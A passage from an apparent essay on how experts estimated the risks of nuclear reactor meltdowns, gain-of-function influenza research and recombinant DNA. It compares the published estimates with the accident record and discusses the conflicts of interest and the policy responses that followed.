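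Lewis's group also found that Rasmussen's team had ignored or evaded some good criticisms of its draft, and that the report was so hard to follow that outsiders could hardly check it. Lewis told the NRC that the executive summary did not summarize the report, and that its writers had meant it as a public statement that reactors were safe. Yet his group called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One member, Frank von Hippel of Princeton, doubted that the method could ever show with much confidence that core melts were far rarer than experience had already shown them to be.

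On 18 January 1979 the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It still supported wider use of the method. Ten weeks later, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

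The accident at Three Mile Island embarrassed people who had quoted the one-in-20,000 estimate, but it made the rest of WASH-1400 more credible. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, whereas WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and human errors contributed a great deal to the risk. Wellock credits the study with identifying the weaknesses that led to the accident. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC was neglecting these findings, so Wellock's assessment is not hindsight, although as the agency's historian he might be generous to it.

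### Counting the meltdowns

Raju takes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a total of 15,247 reactor-years of operation by the end of 2012. If the WASH-1400 estimate held for all the world's reactors, the expected number of core melts would be

15,247 × 1/20,000 = 0.76

The IAEA keeps no full public list of such accidents, so counts differ. Raju counts every commercial reactor in which a significant amount of fuel melted, which gives eight: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three at Fukushima. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) recognises only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as accidents.

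| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years per accident | Number compared with the predicted 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju's full list | 8 | 1,906 | 10.5 times |
| Raju's list, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 2,541 | 7.9 times |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 5 | 3,049 | 6.6 times |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as one | 3 | 5,082 | 3.9 times |

Raju is right to count Fukushima as three accidents when calculating a rate per reactor-year, since each reactor contributed its own years to the total. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence against the estimate. If Fukushima counts as one accident and the estimate is right, the chance of at least six accidents is about one in 7,000, and the chance of at least three is about 4%.

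WASH-1400 covered only American light-water reactors, and Chernobyl and Saint-Laurent used quite different designs. American reactors had run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years by 2012. At the estimated rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number in that time was 0.2. One happened, and the chance of at least one was about 18% if the estimate was right. The American record therefore cannot refute the estimate, but the worldwide record suggests that it was several times too low for reactors in general.

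Manufacturers and officials have since claimed far lower frequencies. The French company Areva calculated that its new reactor, the EPR, would suffer core damage once in 1.4 million reactor-years, and Indian officials gave a figure of once in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam. Even with a count of only six accidents, Raju calculates a chance of about 4 in 10<sup>24</sup> that the true worldwide rate is as low as the Kudankulam figure.

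The manufacturers' figures are for new designs and the accidents happened in old ones, so the accident record may not apply to them. Raju tries to account for this by assuming that the accident rate falls steadily as the industry gains experience, and still finds less than one chance in a billion that today's rate is as low as the EPR figure. But he also assumes that reactors have become at most 50 times safer since the first commercial ones, while the EPR would have to be about 700 times safer than the average in his record. His result therefore depends heavily on that assumption. He has shown that past experience doesn't support the manufacturers' figures, but not that they are false. Nobody will be able to check them soon, because at the claimed rate 440 EPRs would be expected to have one accident in about 3,000 years.

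Some safety analysts reply that critics misunderstand what the numbers are for. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis*, as Raju quotes it, describes calculated frequencies as "not thought to represent the true risks" but useful in technical discussions between regulators and industry. That use is sensible, because an error common to the estimates for two designs may cancel out when engineers compare them. The analysts' reply is harder to reconcile with public statements such as an Indian official's claim that the odds of an accident were "1-in-infinity".

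Raju suspects that the companies don't believe their own figures, because they have refused to sell reactors to India unless the law protects them from liability. If accidents happened once in 10 million reactor-years, insurance up to India's legal limit would cost about 2,500 rupees (some $40) per reactor per year. Insuring against $200 billion of damage, a high estimate for Fukushima, would cost only $20,000 a year. The refusal suggests that a company would not risk its survival on the calculation. It does not show what the company's engineers think, because the company may refuse even a tiny chance of bankruptcy, or fear lawsuits more than accidents.

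Analysts commonly assume that the share of starting events that go on to damage the core equals the long-run chance that the safety systems are unavailable. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that this assumption makes the estimated frequency of core damage too low.

### How many people did the accidents kill?

The record looks much better for deaths than for melted cores. Chernobyl was the only one of the eight reactors on Raju's list to cause deaths from radiation sickness. About 30 people died within a few months, and in 2005 United Nations agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. Projections that include very small doses across Europe are several times higher. At Fukushima, United Nations scientists have found no increase in cancer that they can attribute to radiation, but Japanese authorities link more than 2,000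 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath.

If Chernobyl eventually kills 4,000 people, it will have caused about one radiation death for every four reactor-years in Raju's total. People who expected any meltdown to kill thousands were wrong, although luck helped at Fukushima, where the wind blew most of the radioactive material out to sea. The engineers' core-melt estimates were probably too low, but many members of the public overestimated how many people a typical meltdown would kill.

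Underestimating how often accidents happen also left the Fukushima plant poorly prepared for a meltdown. Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, reports that operators had to borrow torches from nearby homes to read their gauges, and that the emergency plans did not mention cooling the cores with seawater. Japan's trade minister later testified that the country's regulator had rejected international standards for disaster response because adopting them "would undermine public trust".

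### When is a failed reactor an exception?

The sociologist Downer asked why people still trusted nuclear risk assessments after Fukushima. He found four arguments that let experts disown the accident, much as the scientists in Gieryn's account shift blame onto others.

Some experts denied that the Fukushima assessment had failed. The tsunami was larger than the worst wave the designers had to allow for, and the American Nuclear Society suggested that the plant's performance could count as a "success" in the circumstances. Downer answers that choosing the worst wave is part of the assessment, so a wrong choice is a failure of the assessment. Others blamed the plant's age or said the problem was specific to Japan. But its reactors were an American design still in use at 23 American plants, and regulators had repeatedly reviewed that design with newer methods and approved it.

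People also blamed the accidents on operators and officials breaking the rules. Some did break them, but so do people in every large organisation, and Downer considers an assessment that ignores this as faulty as one that gets the frequency of earthquakes wrong. Finally, people argued that experts had found and corrected the mistake. Downer grants that this improves the next assessment, but nobody can say by how much, because the next accident may come from something else the analysts left out.

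The same explanations had proved wrong before. In 1983 the head of the IAEA's safety division wrote that a meltdown like Three Mile Island was "practically impossible" in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. After the Chernobyl accident, Western officials called it "a Soviet accident, not a nuclear accident". Raju recounts that in January 2011, two months before the tsunami struck Fukushima, the World Nuclear Association said that even a core melt with a breached containment could not cause a major radiological disaster in any Western design.

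Downer accepts that scientists are often right to keep a theory when one result contradicts it. Someone who finds that water boils at 98°C should suspect the thermometer. But they can then test the thermometer, and an explanation for a nuclear accident should be testable in the same way. If poor Japanese regulation caused Fukushima, inspectors should find that better regulators elsewhere had already dealt with the same danger. The NRC checked and found that its own assessments did not "adequately weigh" threats to emergency generators, so the claim that the problem was peculiar to Japan failed a fair test.

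After an accident, assessors should also allow more for surprises. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all involved dangers that the people responsible had taken too lightly, a rate of about one such surprise in 5,000 reactor-years. Suppose that repairs since then have removed nine tenths of these dangers. The rest would still cause an accident about once in 50,000 reactor-years, so a calculation from known causes that gave one in a million reactor-years would be about 20 times too low. The chance of a flawed argument in the collider reports poses the same problem, but for reactors the accidents give a rough idea of its size. An expert who repairs the known fault and then quotes the old frequency, or a lower one, is ignoring the accident as evidence that the estimate was too low.

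Downer (2016) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that experts can know how reliable airliners are but not how reliable reactors are. He sometimes asks too much, since an assessment can be useful without being free of error. His better question is how many accidents people would have to accept before they could trust the numbers. Airliners have made billions of flights and had thousands of accidents from which engineers could learn. Even so, Boeing estimated that the batteries in its new 787 would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, and they did so twice in the first 52,000. The airline industry found its mistake almost at once, whereas a reactor estimate wrong by the same factor could go unnoticed for decades.

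Researchers disagree about how much the nuclear industry has learned. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no improvement over time, depending on which list of accidents they used. A study of 216 nuclear accidents and incidents (abstract published by the Rising Powers Initiative) found that they had become rarer but more severe. It estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima over 60 to 150 years. Critics' estimates are also hard to check. If Rose and Sweeting's estimate is right, the world's roughly 440 reactors would average slightly more than one core melt per decade, but there would still be about a 30% chance of a decade without any.

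## Why did virologists and their critics disagree about the risk of a laboratory pandemic?

Since 2011 virologists have argued with critics, many of them also scientists, about *gain-of-function* experiments, which give a virus or other germ new properties, such as spreading more easily between mammals. The two sides' estimates of the chance that such work would start a pandemic differed by a factor of about 40 million. Enough reactors have melted down to show roughly how far wrong nuclear engineers' estimates were, but virologists have no comparable record, because nobody keeps a full count of laboratory accidents and scientists still disagree about whether one started the COVID-19 pandemic.

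### The 2011 experiments

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison each reported making altered bird flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to know whether bird flu could cause a human pandemic and which changes in wild viruses should worry health officials.

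Fouchier described his result as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, wanted the journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. It later relented, and both papers appeared in 2012.

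In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this research for 60 days. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that they defended its safety and importance in the same announcement, and that the pause lasted a year. The flu researchers were responding to other people's alarm, whereas the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had raised the alarm about their own work. The flu researchers' pause is therefore poor evidence that they thought the danger was large.

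Two organised camps formed in July 2014. The Cambridge Working Group warned that creating new, highly transmissible strains of dangerous viruses "poses substantially increased risks", in a statement quoted in ZNetwork's *an accident waiting to happen*. The group wanted such work curtailed until someone had assessed the risks objectively. Scientists for Science replied that researchers could study dangerous germs safely and that the work was essential. Critics had already complained in CIDRAP's *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014) that supporters had offered no estimate of the risk beyond the word "safe".

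That October the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more transmissible or more harmful in mammals. It wanted an assessment of the risks and benefits before it decided what to fund.

### Two estimates, 40 million times apart

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who directed a health security centre, published a rough calculation that December. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied three numbers:

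expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads widely × deaths if it does

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance of a laboratory infection from American records of laboratories that handled the most dangerous pathogens. Four infections occurred at biosafety level 3, the second strictest of four levels, in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Models of flu outbreaks put the chance that an infection would spread widely at 5% to 60%. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a new strain might kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. They calculated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did such work.

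The paper estimates that a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, but the lower figure appears to be a mistake. The paper's assumptions give a minimum of about 17 million, which also fits its figure of 2,000 expected deaths.

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), started from the same records and adjusted them for the precautions in his own laboratory:

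1. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he put the chance of infection below one in 70,000 for each worker per year.
2. He divided this by 10 to allow for airtight cabinets, extra training and staff who worked in pairs.
3. Vaccination would prevent 65% of the remaining infections, and antiviral drugs 80% of what was left. With ten workers, the laboratory would have less than one infection in a million years.
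4. He took the 5% to 60% chance of spread and divided it by 100, because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus.
5. He divided it by 100 again because quarantine would leave the worker in contact with one other person at most, and then by two because the virus had adapted to ferrets and not to people.

| For one laboratory in one year | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Size of the gap |
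|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a laboratory infection | 1 in 500 | Less than 1 in 1 million | 2,000 times |
| Chance that it spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000 times |
| Chance of both | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | 40 million times |
| Deaths if it spreads | 17 million to 1.4 billion | No figure | – |
| Expected deaths | 2,000 to 1.4 million | No figure | – |

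The largest part of the gap comes from disagreement about the chance of spread. Fouchier also thought the assumed death toll was unrealistic, but that objection hardly affects his conclusion. Even if an escaped virus killed 1.4 billion people, his highest figure for the chance of escape would imply only about 0.04 expected deaths a year.

Three of Fouchier's adjustments are round numbers not based on measurements: the factor of 10 for better equipment and training, and the two factors of 100. Together they account for a factor of 100,000, and without them the two estimates would differ by a factor of about 400. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew how much safer his equipment made the work, but he called his figures conservative.

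Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called the factor of 10 arbitrary. They estimated that vaccines and drugs would reduce spread by a factor of five to eight, and only if someone noticed the infection in time. Quarantine would also fail if nobody noticed the infection. They added that many workers in the original records were already vaccinated and treated, so Fouchier had counted some of that protection twice.

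Critics also objected to how Fouchier used the absence of viral infections. Under a standard statistical rule, an event that has not happened in N trials could still have a true rate of up to about 3/N. With no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the rate could be up to 0.15% a year, which is close to the 0.2% that Fouchier was trying to replace.

Accidents can also bypass a laboratory's precautions. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they believed it was harmless. If there is a 1% chance each year that Fouchier's safeguards fail to apply in a similar way, and a 0.01% chance of a pandemic when that happens, the overall chance is one in a million a year, about 33,000 times his highest figure. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed calculations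 on this point. The argument applies much more strongly here than to the colliders because people are known to make this kind of mistake.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has weaknesses too. They acknowledged that it might be too high for laboratories with better-than-average safeguards, for vaccinated workers, or for a virus that spreads between ferrets but not people. It might be too low because their 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, and because some countries have looser standards. Fouchier was right that an average across many pathogens is a poor guide to one well-equipped flu laboratory. But Lipsitch and Inglesby started from actual infections and gave a wide range, whereas Fouchier reached a waiting time longer than the age of the universe by multiplying several optimistic guesses.

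Both sides had a stake in the risk estimates. Fouchier declared that the European Union and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded his research and that he was an inventor on a related patent. Lipsitch had already predicted in print that an impartial assessment would find the risks unjustifiable, so a low estimate would have embarrassed him.

### Are ferrets like people?

When Fouchier estimated the risks of the research, he questioned whether changes that help a virus spread between ferrets also help it spread between people. The benefits of the research depended on this being true, because finding those changes in wild viruses could then give early warning of a pandemic. If it is false, the experiments are safer but the warning is less useful.

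Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that one in four ferret-adapted strains is dangerous to people. The risk would then fall only to a quarter of their estimate, and they still considered that exceptionally high. But health officials who used the results to identify dangerous wild viruses would be wrong at least three times out of four.

*Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (Buhnerkempe, Gostic et al., 2015) compared 240 estimates of how flu spreads in ferrets and in people. Differences in how well subtypes of the virus spread among ferrets explained 66% of the variation in how well they spread among people. This link is too strong for anyone to assume that a ferret-adapted virus is harmless, though it leaves considerable doubt about any particular strain.

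### The commissioned assessment

The US government paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) summarises the results of the eight-month study, which Casagrande led. The study mainly compared the risks of altered viruses with those of natural ones. It concluded that a flu virus that spread like a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain. Most other alterations would create less risk than the 1918 flu virus, which killed tens of millions of people. The study also found that some of the research had benefits that other methods could not provide, particularly for seasonal flu vaccines.

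The firm also gave a tentative estimate of the absolute risk, which Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, quotes and criticises. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 flu laboratories over 20 years. It supposed that three had gone unreported and calculated that such laboratories would start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz, a fellow at an arms control organisation, adapted Gryphon's numbers to altered bird flu in a more secure laboratory. In the calculation below, the first number is the yearly chance of an infection, the second is the chance that it leads to a pandemic, and the third is the number of deaths:

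0.000045 × 0.004 × 90 million ≈ 16 expected deaths per laboratory per year

Klotz's estimate of the chance of a pandemic is about 550 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest and 6,000 times higher than Fouchier's highest. Klotz pointed out that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 16 people a year. Kent had similarly objected to 120 expected deaths from a collider.

Gryphon gave an infected worker a 2% chance of starting a local outbreak, and a local outbreak a 20% chance of becoming a pandemic. Klotz argued that one worker could start a pandemic directly, so the first step was unnecessary and the true figure might be 50 times higher. But any pandemic has to begin with some local spread, so removing the step altogether is a mistake. It is more useful to ask whether 2% is too low, which depends on how often infected workers stay at home.

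Both camps criticized the Gryphon study at the NSABB's January 2016 meeting (minutes in NSABB, 2016). Inglesby said that the 1918 virus should not be the standard for acceptable risk, and that the study's account of the benefits mostly reflected supporters' opinions. Fouchier complained that Gryphon had ignored his laboratory's extra precautions. Kanta Subbarao, a flu researcher at the NIH, thought the study understated the danger of not doing the research. Casagrande agreed that the absolute estimates were the weakest part and said that nobody should base policy on them.

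Gryphon could not do better because the data it needed did not exist. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) wrote that human error was the main source of danger. For example, someone was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. But they found only one set of measurements of human error from biological laboratories, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians, so they had to borrow the other error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no comprehensive system for recording laboratory accidents, and the number of its high-containment laboratories was unknown.

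The funding pause ended in December 2017. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes the framework that replaced it, under which the health department would review proposals to make a germ more transmissible or more harmful if the resulting germ was likely to spread widely and cause serious illness. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) were still asking the government to publish those reviews.

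### Statements on the origin of COVID-19

COVID-19 appeared in December 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a leading laboratory for studying bat coronaviruses. On 19 February 2020, *The Lancet* published a letter in which 27 scientists wrote that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They cited genetic studies that pointed to an origin in wildlife and declared no competing interests.

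Peter Daszak, one of the 27, had drafted the letter. He was president of EcoHealth Alliance, which had passed US government research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In June 2021, after readers complained, *The Lancet* published an addendum in which Daszak described EcoHealth's work in China, including research on bat coronaviruses. He had an obvious stake that readers of the original letter should have known about.

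The letter would have been too confident even if Daszak had had no such ties. Genetic evidence that a virus comes from wildlife counts against the idea that someone designed it, but a researcher can catch a natural virus while collecting or storing samples. The signatories grouped every alternative under "conspiracy theories", and so dismissed an ordinary kind of accident together with rumours of a biological weapon. This was boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, because it placed people who asked about an accident outside reasonable scientific discussion.

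In March 2020 five scientists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory scenario for the origin of Covid-19 was plausible. Messages that a congressional committee later released show that some of them had taken such scenarios seriously a few weeks earlier. The scientists say new evidence changed their minds, but their readers saw only the confident conclusion. In May 2021 another 18 scientists, including Lipsitch, wrote in *Science* that an accidental laboratory release and natural spillover from animals both remained viable explanations.

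The main evidence for a natural origin comes from the Huanan market, which sold live wild animals. Many of the earliest known patients lived near it or had visited it, and investigators found the virus and genetic traces of susceptible animals in samples from the same stalls. SARS had earlier reached people through the wildlife trade. Michael Worobey, a biologist who had signed the *Science* letter, later led a study that concluded the market was the early centre of the outbreak. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and officials may have missed early patients elsewhere because they were looking for people with a link to it.

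The case for a laboratory accident is more circumstantial. The outbreak began far from the bats that carry the virus's closest known relatives, in the city where researchers kept a large collection of related viruses. A rejected 2018 grant proposal that involved the Wuhan institute included plans to modify such viruses, and China has not released records that could rule out an accident. But nobody has shown that the institute had the COVID-19 virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the outbreak, and no case of an infected worker has been confirmed.

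In February 2024 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research organisation, published a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts from 47 countries. On average they put the chance that COVID-19 had a natural origin at 77%. They gave a 21% chance to a research accident, which the Lancet letter had called a conspiracy theory. Most of the experts favoured a natural origin, as the letter had, but one in five thought it no more likely than the alternatives. The survey measured expert opinion and cannot settle which explanation is right.

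In June 2025 an advisory group of the World Health Organization (WHO) also concluded that most of the available evidence supported a natural origin. The group could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the information it had requested about early patients, market animals and the Wuhan laboratories. One member resigned shortly before the report came out, and three others asked for their names to be removed from the report.

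The origin of the pandemic remains unresolved. Daszak's conflict of interest is a reason to give less weight to his assurance, but it is not evidence that the virus leaked from a laboratory.

### Who is qualified to judge laboratory safety?

A virologist can say whether a virus looks engineered, or how well a vaccine should work against it. The risk of a laboratory pandemic also depends on how often tired workers mislabel tubes, whether they report a fever, and how many outbreaks die out without intervention. Specialists in human error, statistics and epidemiology know more about these factors than most virologists do. The Lancet letter addressed a question that required both kinds of expertise, but it relied mostly on evidence about the virus.

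But outsiders cannot assess a laboratory without help from the people who work there. Gryphon interviewed only researchers about details such as how often staff performed an experiment and how much virus they used, because nobody else knew. It also had trouble recruiting scientists who avoided gain-of-function work, so people who thought the experiments necessary had more influence on its account of the benefits. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) mocks outsiders who imagine that her field is unregulated, and writes that virologists "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks". Her complaint is fair, but the CDC's laboratories were also subject to strict rules when they had accidents in 2014.

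Government oversight also had a conflict of interest. At the 2016 meeting Kenneth Berns, a member of the NSABB, acknowledged that the NIH funded gain-of-function research and had an interest in seeing it continue. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it both promoted and regulated reactors.

American policy has since moved sharply towards the critics. In May 2025 President Trump ordered new restrictions, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without any being issued. The White House approved the restrictions on 20 July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) summarises as work that makes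 a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways. According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), the policy covers experiments based on their possible consequences, whereas earlier rules covered a limited list of pathogens.

An independent committee will now review risky proposals in place of the agencies that fund them, according to an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). This removes the conflict that Berns described, but it has not satisfied the critics. Lipsitch, who had campaigned for stricter rules, said that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would frighten scientists away from all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads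 slowly.

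## When researchers raised the alarm about their own work, were they right?

The flu researchers who paused their work in 2012 were responding to critics. In three other cases, insiders raised the alarm first: biologists about recombinant DNA in the 1970s, programmers about the year 2000 bug, and synthetic biologists about "mirror life" in 2024. People who call their own work dangerous usually have something to lose, so their warnings seem more trustworthy than reassurances. But the warning about recombinant DNA has been tested most thoroughly, and the biologists who gave it exaggerated that danger and set others aside.

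### The experiment that Paul Berg stopped

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When Mertz described the plan on a summer course, Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. He feared that the altered bacteria might carry cancer-causing genes into people.

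Berg was outraged at first, according to Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025). But after talking to colleagues, lawyers and philosophers, he could not convince himself that the experiment was free of risk. He would have accepted the risk for himself, but he doubted he had the right to impose it on the people around him. By the end of 1971 he had stopped the experiment.

There was already some evidence that SV40 did not harm people. Manufacturers had grown early polio vaccine in monkey cells, and some batches contained the virus. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that about 100 scientists met in January 1973 to review the dangers of laboratory viruses. The available data on several million vaccinated people did not suggest any change in their cancer rates. This was reassuring about the virus, but it could not show what would happen if gut bacteria carried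 its genes.

Later that year Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made the technique much simpler. When Boyer described the work at a conference in June, someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. Scientists around the world observed the moratorium, although many thought it unnecessary.

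### Asilomar and the rules that followed

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the research could resume. Most were molecular biologists, and many knew little about infectious disease. When one working group proposed elaborate precautions, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with germs that cause epidemics. They admitted that they probably had too little.

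On the third evening, lawyers described what might happen to the scientists in court if someone fell ill. Berg later said they "put the fear of God into the audience", according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement that would let most experiments resume under safeguards matched to their estimated risk and postpone the most dangerous. Four or five people voted against it the next day, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the call for a moratorium.

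The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules almost immediately and issued full guidelines in 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the guidelines set a level of physical containment for each experiment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out (P4). They also set a level of biological containment, based on how poorly the bacteria would survive outside the laboratory. At the middle level of biological containment, researchers had to use strains so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive an escape.

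The public had heard little about the subject before Asilomar, and many people were alarmed. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary moratorium, and by 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, none of which became law. In February 1978 Berg drafted a letter saying that more than 250 studies had given no indication of harm. The NIH relaxed its rules at the end of that year, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. The guidelines were easy to relax partly because they were designed to be changed. The biochemist Maxine Singer, one of the Asilomar organisers, explains in Yanow (1979), *Interview with Dr. Maxine F. Singer*, that the revised version contained procedures for its own constant revision.

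### Did the biologists overestimate the danger?

By the standard of later knowledge, the researchers who raised the alarm about recombinant DNA overestimated the risk. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that the overwhelming assessment was that scientists who had seen no risk at all were right. By then, researchers had done millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. Biologists had also learned that species exchange DNA in nature, so the barrier that the experiments seemed to breach had never been complete. They had also found that animal genes contain interruptions that a cell has to edit out, which makes these genes harder for bacteria to use than anyone at Asilomar knew.

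It is less clear whether the biologists overestimated the danger on the evidence they had in 1975. Anderson and a colleague presented experiments suggesting that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass its new genes to other gut bacteria. One working group had made similar calculations, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to reflect on them. A further conference dismissed the idea that the strain could become a dangerous germ, but not until 1977. On the other hand, the scientists had postponed many of the experiments that could have settled the question, because those experiments might be hazardous.

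*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found neither strong evidence that disaster had been close nor a strong argument for safety that the scientists should have noticed. Berg told Grace that many of his colleagues now say "we should have known better." He himself still thought caution had been sensible, given the lack of data.

Berg's defence works best for the moratorium, which lasted about seven months, applied to a few kinds of experiment, and gave scientists time to think. The rules that followed are harder to defend. At Asilomar one group put all experiments with random pieces of animal DNA in its highest class of hazard. It was especially suspicious of mammalian DNA, which it thought more likely to contain human pathogens. The group was speculating, and its classification would have sent ordinary research into scarce high-security laboratories. The private doubts of Berg's committee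 were closer to the truth than the rules that resulted from its warning.

Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines, argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by the later absence of accidents or by the later benefits of the research. That is fair to the people who had to decide, but the absence of accidents is still evidence about whether their estimate of the risk was correct.

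The biologists also overestimated their safeguards. The geneticist George Church told Grace that he and others had retested one of them, which was to remove a gene that *E. coli* needs to make its own nutrients. They found that the disabled bacteria could survive on nutrients leaking from ordinary *E. coli* that had burst open, as might happen in a gut or a sewer. If the hybrids had been as dangerous as people feared, this safeguard might have failed to contain them.

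### What Asilomar left out

The conference's main critics object more to the dangers it left out than to its estimate of the danger it considered. The organisers excluded biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, as Sundaram noted, and said little about commerce. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, complained that they had assessed the experiments scientists wanted to do and ignored commercial ventures and other uses or misuses outside universities.

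The omission of weapons is the most striking, because one of the conference's working groups wrote that military applications were "perhaps the greatest potential for biohazards" and called for an international ban. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the organisers knew that many participants were worried about biological warfare but feared an alarmist reaction. They pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered the subject. The Soviet Union, which had signed the convention and sent scientists to Asilomar, later used recombinant DNA in a secret weapons programme. Berg told Grace that the scientists felt they could say little of use about weapons, but after the conference David Baltimore, one of the organisers, asked the US arms control agency whether the convention prohibited such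 weapons work.

Commercial interests were already involved. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and that Berg knew. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Stanford argued that a patent would help it make users follow safety rules, but Yi finds little evidence that it did, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. The activist magazine Science for the People reported in *Dealing With Experts* that molecular biologists were giving briefings on Wall Street.

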